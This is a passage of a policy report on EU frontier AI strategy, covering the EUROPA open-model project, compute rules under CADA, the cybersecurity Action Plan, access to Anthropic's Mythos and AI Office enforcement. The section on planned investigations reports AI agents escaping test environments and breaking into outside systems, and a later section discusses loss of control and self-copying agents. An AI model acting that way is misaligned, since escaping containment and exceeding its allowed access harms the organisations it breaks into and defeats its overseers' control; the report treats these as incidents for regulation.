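The consortium has also committed to open weights before anyone knows the test results. The terms of a competition cannot override the AI Act, so a model with unacceptable risks would have to stay unpublished. This will probably not be a problem for the first version. A model trained with about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP will probably be weaker in mid-2027 than open models that people can already download, and would add little risk. But publishing the weights will become harder to justify as EUROPA gets closer to its official goal.

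### CADA's promise of compute for later projects

Article 8 of CADA would let the Commission recognise "frontier AI priority projects" chosen through open calls. A project would have to meet three criteria:

- It is a pioneering project that focuses on supporting and scaling up frontier AI technologies.
- At least three member states take part. The body in charge is either a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form for joint digital projects, or another entity eligible for EU funding.
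- The participating states pool computing time and other resources for the project.

EUROPA might not qualify in its present form. Its two publicly named members come from Italy and Germany, so it would need a member from at least one more country. It would also need computing time from national governments.

Under Article 9, the EU would have to at least match the computing resources that member states contribute. If three countries each gave 2 million H100-hours, for example, the EU would add at least 6 million. The combined 12 million hours would provide about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, slightly less than EUROPA's award under the assumption above.

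The duty applies only as far as the EU's own share of EuroHPC time allows. According to a recital, the change must not interrupt projects that already have computing time. Under the same recital, the EU would match national contributions "on a proportional basis", which is vaguer than the article's "at least match", so a member state could pledge its hours without knowing how many the EU would add. Free time on gigafactories could ease the shortage once they are built.

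CADA is unlikely to become law before EUROPA's planned release, so Article 9 would help a successor rather than the first model. The three criteria do not require open weights, so a consortium could receive matched public compute and keep its model closed unless the Commission made openness a condition of the call.

### No safety condition on the compute

CADA attaches no safety, evaluation or security condition to this computing time, in Articles 8 and 9 or elsewhere. Article 2 defines frontier AI only by how capable and general a model is, and Article 4 describes frontier models as "strategic assets", including in cybersecurity.

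Annex I in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets the research goals that priority projects must support, but it does not add a condition either. Its goal for frontier AI covers reasoning, understanding different kinds of data, and acting as an agent, but does not mention safety. The goal for robots and other physical AI does include safe operation, and the one for AI agents includes "rigorous security standards".

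Recital 16 comes closest to a safety requirement. In it, the European Commission wrote that Europe needs frontier capacity so that the AI transition follows "Union values, safety standards and long-term economic interests", but this aim imposes no duty on a project. The published terms of the Grand Challenge require compliance with the AI Act, which the winner would have to follow anyway.

The Commission could defend the omission by arguing that the AI Act already covers the most capable models, and that a second set of rules would burden the few European developers able to attempt such a model. This argument is reasonable for models above the Act's threshold. It is weaker for a mixture-of-experts model that stays below it, because public compute could then help produce a capable open model that no outsider has to examine.

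Conditions on a grant are also easier to enforce than conditions on a finished open model. EuroHPC could release the computing time in stages and hold back the later hours until it had seen a safety plan or the first test results. The Commission could write these conditions into its calls without waiting for Parliament and the Council to amend CADA. It should do so before training starts, because steps such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data are expensive to take afterwards.

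### Other public efforts and their budgets

The European Commission's July 2026 cybersecurity plan lists several other efforts to build European frontier AI. The Commission is funding a network of frontier AI laboratories under the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), and research to scale "safe and secure AI towards the frontier" under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

The European Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission is trying to set up with France and Germany, would back risky research, attract talent and help researchers start companies. The AI Office's expert forum on frontier AI advises on the initiative.

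A proposed strategic tech equity facility (STEF) would buy shares in companies and infrastructure. Its early investment is meant to encourage private investors to put in much larger sums. The Commission began consulting member states and the European Investment Bank Group about it in June 2026. Frontier AI would have to compete for the money with clean energy, biotechnology and possibly defence.

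Supporters of a more ambitious idea, "CERN for AI", want European countries to pool money, chips and researchers in one institution, as they do for particle physics at CERN near Geneva. RAISE, by contrast, funds a network of laboratories. One institution could carry out larger training runs and protect its weights more easily, while a network is easier for governments to agree on because more countries get a share. CERN is also an imperfect model for a laboratory that builds commercial products, because its physicists don't have to release products before competitors do.

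Germany has its own competition, run by SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* describes a 24-month contest to build up to three frontier laboratories. SPRIND excludes incremental improvements to existing model designs, so it is betting that Europe will do better by trying a new approach than by catching up with the current one. EUROPA is closer to attempting the latter.

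The table compares these efforts with the gigafactories. EUROPA's award is computing time, worth about €26 million at an assumed €2 per H100-hour.

| Effort | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | Computing time worth roughly €26 million | Awarded in June 2026 |
| RAISE frontier laboratories | No amount in the July plan | The Commission is funding them |
| European Frontier AI Initiative | No amount in the July plan | In preparation |
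| STEF | No amount in the July plan | Proposal |
| "CERN for AI" | No agreed budget | Idea |
| SPRIND's competition | €125 million, with up to €1 billion to follow | Applications closed in June 2026 |
| Gigafactories | €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private | Tender open, mostly without firm funding |

The Commission wrote in the July plan that sovereign frontier AI will require investment of "hundreds of billions of euro", only part of which can come from public funds. The sums in the table total about €31 billion, less than a sixth of even €200 billion. Nearly all of the €31 billion is for gigafactories, which will also serve customers who do not train frontier models.

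The Commission did not explain in the plan how it arrived at "hundreds of billions". The amount is plausible for staying at the frontier over the long term, since large American cloud companies announce investments on that scale in a single year, but it is far more than one open model costs. Sharka argues that Europe already has the machines it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. That is a fair point about a single training run, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for experiments, staff and a larger successor every few months, and a one-year award covers little of that.

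### Whether a public model would be good enough to use

The best argument for EUROPA is that it would give Europe engineers who can train the next large model, which downloading someone else's model would not. In a statement by Domyn (2026), Sharka called the expertise and infrastructure even more important than the model itself. If the consortium keeps its promise of reproducibility, European users could also learn more about the model's origins than they can with most Chinese models.

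A public project can also serve people whom investors overlook. According to aicentral, private developers concentrate on widely spoken languages and their home markets, and no private European consortium has trained a frontier model for all 24 official EU languages. A ministry in Malta or Estonia might prefer a model that handles its language well to a more capable one that does not.

Open weights also protect the public's investment if a foreign company buys the developer. The Canadian company Cohere acquired Aleph Alpha, one of Germany's best-known AI developers, in April 2026, and aicentral warns that a government's hopes for sovereignty can fail because private investors want to sell. Domyn is also privately owned and could be sold to a foreign buyer. If that happened after the release, Europeans would still have the model's weights, although they would lose the team.

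One argument against EUROPA is its limited compute. The model might only just reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that many models had passed more than two years before its planned release. Better training methods could still make it much stronger than those earlier models for the same compute, but its rivals will use these methods too, with many more chips.

In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), most of the experts who advise the AI Office seem to want Europe to start by removing barriers to private investment, including scarce growth capital and legal uncertainty about training data. They stressed that private investment drives frontier development worldwide. Only some recommended adding selective public bets.

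Earlier public projects give little reason to expect wide use. In *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, OpenEuroLLM, a public project for European languages, promises to publish its data, documentation, training code and evaluation measures. That is more openness than the Grand Challenge requires, yet Europeans still mostly use American and Chinese open models. Openness has evidently not been enough to win users, although the earlier public models were also much smaller than EUROPA's will be.

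Mistral is the more encouraging precedent. It has attracted enough private money to build its own data centre while publishing many of its models, and it has to keep improving them because its customers can leave. A public consortium with one year of free computing time is under less pressure to improve its models. It could also take customers from Mistral with a subsidised product, which would conflict with the policy's aim of strengthening European AI. The two could instead complement each other if Mistral and other companies built commercial services on EUROPA's weights.

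Users will have to pay for computing power to run the model, even if the licence is free. At two bytes per parameter, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, so a user would need at least ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the calculations for each token but not the memory needed. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut the minimum to three chips, usually with some loss of quality. Small companies and town councils will mostly need a cloud provider to run the model for them, or smaller versions that they can run themselves.

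aicentral also criticises the choice of a single winner, which leaves no fallback if EUROPA fails. This overstates Europe's dependence on one project, since Mistral, OpenEuroLLM and SPRIND's laboratories would continue. Splitting 1,500 chips among several teams would also have made a competitive model even less likely.

EUROPA is therefore easier to justify as a multilingual model for public services and a way to train engineers than as a substitute for the best American systems. Lagging behind those systems matters most in cybersecurity, which CADA singles out for frontier projects, because a defender whose model is a year behind may miss flaws that attackers can find. A model that is a year behind could be adequate for translating forms or searching a ministry's archives, provided somebody pays to maintain it. When it announced the competition, the Commission set a minimum size for the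 model but no target for how many people or organisations should use it.

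## Preparing for misuse and for loss of access

The EU's preparations for very capable AI are most advanced in cybersecurity. The Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI in July 2026. That spring, Anthropic had withheld a powerful model from most of the world, and the US government had then made the company switch off two newer models.

### Mythos and who in Europe could use it

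Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed expert-level cybersecurity tests more than 70% of the time, according to AISI results that CEPS cites. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

Because attackers could use the same skill, Anthropic limited early access to members of the Project Glasswing programme, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Nobody in Europe outside the UK had early access, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*.

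The EU spent weeks seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to negotiate, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Meanwhile, European banks looked for alternatives, and BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with a Parisian AI company. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, which made it the first EU body with access (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

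Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which has more safeguards. The company switched both off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company could not easily sort its users by nationality (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

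In September, about three months after the original agreement, the Commission confirmed to Techzine that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not have the newer version 5.1. Its access helps hospitals and grid operators only indirectly, through the advice ENISA gives them and the flaws it reports. Weeks of talks persuaded Anthropic to include ENISA, but they did not protect its access against an order from Washington.

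### From early warning to repair

The measures in the Action Plan build on one another. Authorities learn of a new capability, evaluators test it, European defenders get access to it and try it out safely, and software makers and users then fix the flaws found with it. The European Commission set the following dates.

| Link | Instrument | Responsible | Promised for | Does it bind anyone? | Early December 2026 |
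|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | AI Act notifications and safety reports | AI Office | Already in force | Yes, developers | In use |
| Evaluation | EU evaluation capacity | Commission | 2027 | No | Not yet due |
| Access | Blueprint for structured access | Commission, with ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 | No | No sign of publication |
| Defensive testing | Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Fourth quarter of 2026 | No | Unclear |
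| Repair | Guidance on AI-powered threats | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Repair | Open-source resilience campaign | ENISA | Pilot in the fourth quarter of 2026 | No | No sign of a launch |

The Commission and ENISA have until 31 December to meet the fourth-quarter dates. Only the item in the first row creates legal duties, and those come from the AI Act, not the plan.

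**Early warning.** The AI Act's duties apply to developers that supply a model in the EU. A developer that shows a new model only to a few American companies may therefore not have to notify the Commission, although that is when Europe most needs the warning. The Commission hopes the Blueprint will encourage companies to announce restricted releases in advance. The scientific panel can also issue a warning if a simple majority of its 60 members agrees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

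The Commission will invite bids to set up a European body that tests models and the safeguards developers put on them. Its work must cover cybersecurity and may cover biotechnology. It would help developers follow the Code of Practice and give the AI Office an independent opinion, but it would not certify models. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission expects the body to be operational in 2027. The plan itself commits only to "support the establishment" of the body that year.

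The Blueprint is to set out which kinds of European organisation should get access to models with advanced cyber skills, how to identify those organisations, and what security they need to keep the models from leaking. Providers will have no new obligations, so a company could still refuse access. But the Blueprint might help companies that are willing to share, because vetting hundreds of foreign hospitals and power companies is expensive, and a common European procedure would do part of that work. Staged access also counts as a safety measure under the Code of Practice.

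**Defensive testing.** On the platform, organisations would try AI tools on simulated copies of critical systems, known as cyber ranges. Simulation is valuable because an automatic repair that works on an office computer could crash the controls of an electricity substation. Participants must provide their own access keys and pay their own costs. An operator without access to closed models could therefore test only open ones, so the platform will be much less useful if the Blueprint fails.

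Repair, the last step, is probably the weakest. In a survey by ENISA, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to install critical updates on critical systems, and 43% went a year without a cybersecurity assessment, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days or even hours. These providers run systems for other organisations, so each delay exposes many customers.

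National policies look better than this. ENISA gives the EU an average score of 71.53 out of 100 for cybersecurity, and since 2024 the number of member states with a national policy on disclosing vulnerabilities has risen from 7 to 17 (Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*). However, the score measures what governments have put in place, but not how quickly a hospital's IT supplier installs an update.

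AI is already finding software flaws faster than volunteers can deal with them. Published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's infrastructure, rose from 55 per week to 230 after AI tools arrived, according to Clubic's *Open source : le code vient d’Europe*. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic, used to receive about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70, Infosecurity Magazine reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. AI can also write fixes, but in tests with students in Amsterdam, almost half of the changes it produced were wrong.

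The open-source campaign is a sensible response to this problem. Governments, companies and other sponsors would volunteer to lend skilled people, AI models or tools to particular projects, starting with software that critical infrastructure depends on. Maintainers need this help more than they need further reports of flaws. Others have already started similar work. The US government announced a repair programme, Gold Eagle, in July, and companies and foundations launched at least five similar projects within two months. ENISA will have to coordinate with them, since Linux's founder has already complained that different researchers use the same AI tools to report the same flaws.

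The Commission also promised a Grand Challenge on AI-assisted repair by the end of 2026. It counts €200 million of EU research and digital funding for AI and cybersecurity under the current budget. The binding rules come from older laws. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The rest of the law applies from December 2027. EU countries have been so slow to put NIS2 into effect that the Commission asked them to do so "as a matter of urgency".

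### Six months for defenders

On 17 June, five days after the American order, CEPS argued for moving quickly. It said Anthropic's restraint protects the public only until someone else releases an equally capable model, and it expects an open equivalent after about six months. Until then, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws first. To show how fast capabilities are improving, CEPS notes that the best AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years.

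Six months is consistent with the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured, but that lag is an average from past models, not a forecast for Mythos. CEPS is less definite later in the text, where its pessimistic scenario has an open equivalent of Mythos appearing within 18 months.

If six months is right, the Commission's timetable is too slow for Mythos Preview, because the period ended in October 2026 and the Blueprint, the platform and the open-source pilot are due by the end of December. Even after a flaw has been found and fixed, an IT provider that takes three months to install the update would use up half of the six months. The plan's measures could still be in place for the next model of this kind, provided they take less time to work than they took to set up.

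CEPS also asks who counts as a defender. The first members of Glasswing were among the world's richest technology companies, and a head start does little for a regional hospital outside the programme. CEPS's hopeful scenario, in which developers routinely show dangerous capabilities to defenders first, depends on including organisations like that hospital.

CEPS argues that Europe's weakness is capacity, since the AI Act already covers most of the problem on paper. It therefore wants the AI Office to test models for offensive capabilities itself, and cites ENISA's long wait for access to Mythos as an example of this weakness.

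This argument is convincing for models on the European market but less so for access, because no EU law requires a company to share a model with European defenders. Even a better-staffed AI Office would have had to ask for access. The first enforcement cases are showing that the law is also unclear about accidents during a developer's internal testing.

### Powers, staff and money at the AI Office

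The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run it, at least equal to the access the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal how the evaluators work. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

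The AI Office needs specialists to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. Epoch AI had counted 25 models above the systemic-risk threshold by early 2025, so the unit had fewer than two people per model, even without counting newer ones. A serious evaluation of one model can occupy a whole team, though not all of these models need close attention.

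Negele and colleagues put the AI Office's funding at €46 million and that of the UK's AISI at £100 million, about two and a half times as much at the exchange rate of the time. The figures date from December 2025 and may not cover the same period, so the comparison is rough. It probably understates the difference in testing capacity, because AISI concentrates on advanced AI while most of the AI Office's staff do other work.

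The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but few European organisations have done this work for frontier developers. Its independence rules could further reduce the number of suitable experts, because it must consider any contract they had with an AI developer in the previous 12 months, and the most experienced evaluators tend to work for developers. It can avoid a lengthy selection by appointing members of the scientific panel directly.

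CFG recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and lists this among its six most urgent measures because the others depend on it. For the AI Office, this would be quicker than waiting for a new evaluation body in 2027, but it would be politically awkward because a few engineers might earn much more than the officials they report to.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

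In the summer of 2026, AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

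Formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

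The main legal dispute is over Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during tests. There is also a practical argument for their view, since developers that risked a fine for every failed experiment might run fewer safety tests or disclose less about them.

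The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Article 55 supports this answer, because its duties also cover risks from a model's development. The research exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, describes how the line between laboratory research and real-world use is already blurred. An agent that reaches live systems by accident is an even harder case, because its developer never meant to run a real-world test.

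The companies' defence may depend on which models they were testing. If a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe, the exemption for work before market release looks weak, especially since the Commission treats all versions built on the same large pre-training run as one model. A company testing an entirely new model has a much better defence. The companies could also object that the Commission could not yet impose fines when OpenAI's incident happened, before 2 August (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

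If the companies won, the Act would barely apply during the period when a developer knows least about what its newest model can do. The Commission would then have to rely on the promises of companies that signed the Code, as both of these did, or ask Parliament and the Council to amend the law. If the Commission won, developers would have a strong reason to improve containment before testing.

The Commission may also investigate two companies whose best cyber models it wants to access. A company could offer access in the hope of lenient treatment, or withhold it in protest. Published criteria for access would reduce the temptation on both sides, which is another reason to finish the Blueprint soon. The investigations could also worsen relations with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

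### If a foreign model disappears

Suppose a hospital group uses a closed American model to summarise patients' records, and an electricity grid operator uses the same model to look for flaws in its software. On a Friday evening the US government bars foreigners from using it, and both lose access within hours.

| Step | Text that applies | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The operators plan for a supplier's failure | NIS2, through national law | It does not specifically require a second AI model |
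| The provider cuts off access | The customer's contract | Neither the AI Act nor the Action Plan requires notice or continued supply |
| Services suffer | NIS2, which requires a report if the disruption is serious | Reporting does not restore the service |
| The EU coordinates a response | The Blueprint's contingency measures, once published | They will be guidance, and only for models with advanced cyber skills |
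| The operators look for a replacement | None that guarantees one | The EU has no designated backup model |
| They put the replacement into use | AI Act rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, and medical-device law where relevant | Someone still has to test the new system |

The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but the AI Act does not let it order a company to keep a model available. Even if it did, the Commission could not overrule an American export order. CADA's assurance levels would not close this gap either.

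The grid operator is somewhat better covered than the hospital, because the Action Plan concerns cybersecurity. The Commission aims to open the AI factories' computers for testing and running cyber defence models, but it set no date. For general uses such as the hospital's, it promised only to "explore" funding, including joint purchases of access by several countries. A joint purchase might get a better price or contract, but it would not bind the American government.

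Both could switch to an open-weight model, and computing power would probably not be the main obstacle. Assume the hospital group has 3,000 staff, each of whom uses 50,000 tokens a day, and that the replacement has 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that comes to:

3,000 × 50,000 × 2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day

An H100 working at 10% of its top speed provides about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, so the group needs one or two chips on average and perhaps five at busy times. Holding such a model in memory takes ten chips, which would be enough for this work. A thousand groups of this size would need at most 10,000 chips, less than half the number in JUPITER, and fewer if they shared chips.

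Preparing the model would take longer than finding the chips, because someone has to connect it to the hospital's records, protect the data and check that its summaries do not leave out an allergy. Article 46 of the AI Act lets national authorities temporarily allow a high-risk system into use to protect life or key infrastructure, which could save time on paperwork but not on these checks. A hospital that had tested an open model in advance could switch in days. The EU could make such a quick switch much more likely by paying for a few tested backup models and reserving some public compute to run them.

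The June suspension was a mild version of this scenario. It affected two models that had been on the market for only days, so no hospital could have come to depend on them. American customers also lost access, which gave Washington a domestic reason to end the ban. Next time, Americans may keep their access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a provider could cut off only foreigners.

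### Risks beyond cybersecurity

The EU has no comparable plan for biological misuse of AI. The Commission mentions biology in the Action Plan mainly as another area that evaluators could cover. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must assess whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, so the first steps exist. The later steps are harder to copy from cybersecurity, because a company can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce. Six months of warning therefore helps less in biology, and it matters more to prevent a dangerous model from spreading.

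Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot easily stop it, has received more attention since the summer. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about such incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. The panel can advise and raise alerts. The Action Plan deals mainly with people who misuse AI, and it makes nobody responsible for tracing and stopping an agent that has copied itself to computers in several countries. National cyber response teams would probably try, using procedures designed for human attackers.

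The EU's AI plans address sudden job losses even less. On employment, the Action Plan covers only training for cybersecurity staff. CFG recommends that governments prepare their tax systems for AI that replaces workers, because countries that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed support. It treats this as a long-term reform rather than one of its urgent measures. Tax is largely a national responsibility, so the EU could do little more than coordinate.

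The broadest framework is the Preparedness Union Strategy, which the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented in March 2025. This non-binding plan covers crises of every kind, from floods to war, and became known for advising households to prepare to manage on their own for 72 hours. It also includes plans for minimum preparedness requirements for essential services such as hospitals. The sudden loss of an AI service would fit well into these, but the strategy predates both Mythos and the American order. The Commission refers to the strategy once in the Action Plan, as a set of objectives that existing cyber laws support, and does not explain which of its crisis procedures would apply if a widely used model disappeared.

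## Rival strategies for combining compute, open models and preparedness

The EU's general crisis strategy and its AI plans barely refer to each other, so it is unclear what should come first when money or time runs short. Think tanks, economists and the Commission's president have offered five answers: write a single plan before spending heavily, bargain for guaranteed access to foreign models, focus on using AI instead of building it, pair open models with defences against misuse, or persuade the leading developers to slow down.

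These proposals have overlapping contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CFG helped write both the single plan and the proposal on open models, and the MIT researcher Michiel Bakker contributed to both the single plan and the strategy on access.

### A single plan, written first

In December 2025, Negele and colleagues recommended that the Commission President order an "AGI Preparedness Report". They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Europe would then have to choose between depending deeply on foreign systems and being marginalised economically and strategically.

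Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for advanced AI to arrive early builds capacity that stays useful if progress slows, while preparing for it to arrive late leaves Europe exposed if it comes sooner. This is convincing for expertise and cyber defence, but less so for chips, which lose value every year. They acknowledge that hundreds of billions spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changes direction. For this reason they favour writing a plan before buying, since Europe may get only a few chances to choose correctly.

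The new report would follow the example of the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. It would need an author with similar political standing and strong technical credibility, a small team with salaries that compete with industry, and a deadline of about six months. The author would present it to the heads of government. The report would determine which uses of AI need full European control, how much compute that takes, and when Europe can safely rely on open-weight models.

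Draghi's report is an awkward precedent because, a year after publication, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations (11%). Negele and colleagues cite this figure but reply that the report still changed how European institutions discuss competitiveness. That is a reasonable defence of a report on economic policy, but a preparedness plan has to be carried out to help, for example, a hospital that has lost its software.

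Events also moved faster than the proposed timetable. A report ordered in January 2026 would have been due in July, after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and the American order that switched off its successor. The report's advice on access would have needed rewriting at least once.

CFG's follow-up, *AI Preparedness*, contains the specific measures that the first report left for later. CFG began with more than forty options, many from its own earlier work. Seven staff members independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each of five scenarios. They also stated their confidence in each option, and each picked a top ten. CFG kept the twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes.

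The table shows its verdicts on three of them.

| Scenario | What happens | Special Compute Zones | Research to harden open models | AI-powered cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open models spread | Valuable | Critical | Valuable |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Essential | Less urgent | Essential |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete and tighten export controls | Critical | Essential | Critical |
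| Diplomacy | An incident or evidence of catastrophic risk leads to international safety rules | Important | Helpful for cooperation | Important |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own development | Critical | Highly valuable | Critical |

This kind of scoring can show which measures a group of specialists would still defend if their forecast turned out to be wrong, which helps exclude measures that would help in only one future. It cannot show how likely each future is, what a measure costs or how much harm it would prevent. A research programme on open models and a reform of capital markets in 27 countries get the same urgency score on a three-point scale. The scorers work for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, so they probably share some blind spots, and seven officials from finance ministries might have chosen a different set of twenty measures.

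CFG calls its scores indicative, and the ranking seems fragile. The executive summary lists hiring AI experts and hardening open models among the six most urgent measures. The conclusion replaces those two with simpler digital rules and stronger leverage in semiconductors.

CFG also warns governments against picking and choosing among the twenty measures, because partial adoption "doesn't deliver partial results". If this were true, the plan would be unlikely to succeed. Even if each measure had a 90% chance of adoption, independently of the others, the chance of getting all twenty would be about 12% (0.9²⁰). If governments carried out the measures at the rate Draghi's recommendations were implemented in their first year, they would complete two of the twenty in a year.

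The claim seems too strong. Some measures do depend on others, such as a CERN for AI, which needs somewhere to train its models. But better cyber defences make an electricity company safer whether or not the EU unifies its capital markets. The scoring cannot support the claim either, because CFG notes in its annex that the method does not capture how the options depend on one another.

### Guaranteed access to foreign models

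In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) concentrate on guaranteed access to foreign models, a choice that Negele and colleagues left open. They consider access to the most capable AI crucial for Europe and a successful European frontier project extremely expensive, though they also cover the option of pursuing one. These are the same experts, including Aghion and Vestager, who called for 15% of world compute in September 2026. They worked without funding from companies, governments or the EU, and not every contributor endorses every part.

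Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) describes a proposal for Europe to commit €100 billion to computing capacity and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors. That is €15 of private money for every euro committed, whereas the Commission hopes for €2 per public euro from the gigafactories. The total of €1.6 trillion equals about 9% of the EU's annual GDP, or 2.2% a year if spent over four years. Most of the money would probably have to come from American technology companies, which would then own much of the new capacity.

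Ownership matters less if the purpose is to bargain. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, written in response to the June suspension, proposes making Europe the best place for American companies to build data centres in return for firm agreements on access. It aims for 20% of world compute within five years.

Schnitzer and colleagues want governments to include AI threats in their crisis plans. Stanciuc reports that they also propose an alliance of willing member states that would use Europe's strengths in the AI supply chain, above all the Dutch company ASML, as leverage. The experts who advise the AI Office gave similar advice in July. In the European Commission's summary, which is not its official position, they name the EU's market size, regulatory strength and industrial base as further sources of leverage. They recommend assessing these assets properly before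 deciding how to use them, and working with partners that face the same constraints.

ASML looks like the EU's strongest source of leverage. It is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Manufacturers need these machines to make almost every advanced AI chip. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own and failed.

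But using ASML as leverage against Washington would be difficult, for reasons Negele and colleagues give. The company relies on American technology, including its Cymer laser division, so American export rules reach its products. Export licences are mainly a national matter, so the Dutch government would have to act and absorb most of the retaliation. Europe also depends on the United States for military protection, cloud services and energy. ASML earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), so almost any restriction would hurt its business. CFG suggests a European fund to compensate companies for such losses.

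The United States may also impose the export limits that Europe hoped to trade for chips. In 2025, ECFR proposed that the EU keep restricting lithography exports to China in exchange for a secure supply of AI chips. Congress is now adding the MATCH Act, which would further limit ASML's sales and servicing in China, to the annual defence bill. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the act. If it passes, the United States will have much less reason to offer anything in return for Europe's restrictions.

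Timing is a further weakness. The United States can cut off a model within hours, while refusing to deliver a new lithography machine reduces chip production only from the date the machine would have started running. Refusing to maintain existing machines would work faster, but many of them belong to manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose chips Europe also needs. Negele and colleagues mention this option only as an extreme scenario and do not recommend it.

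Europe's market is a more usable form of leverage, because AI developers need foreign customers to recover the cost of training. The EU is the largest trading partner of the United States, with $976 billion of trade in 2024, and it has attached conditions to market access before, such as requiring Switzerland to accept the free movement of people. But this gives Europe influence mainly over companies, and the American government, not a company, ordered the June suspension. Between governments, pressure currently seems to run from the United States to Europe. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes transatlantic leverage as asymmetric, and notes that Europeans have promised to buy American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States to avoid higher tariffs and export controls.

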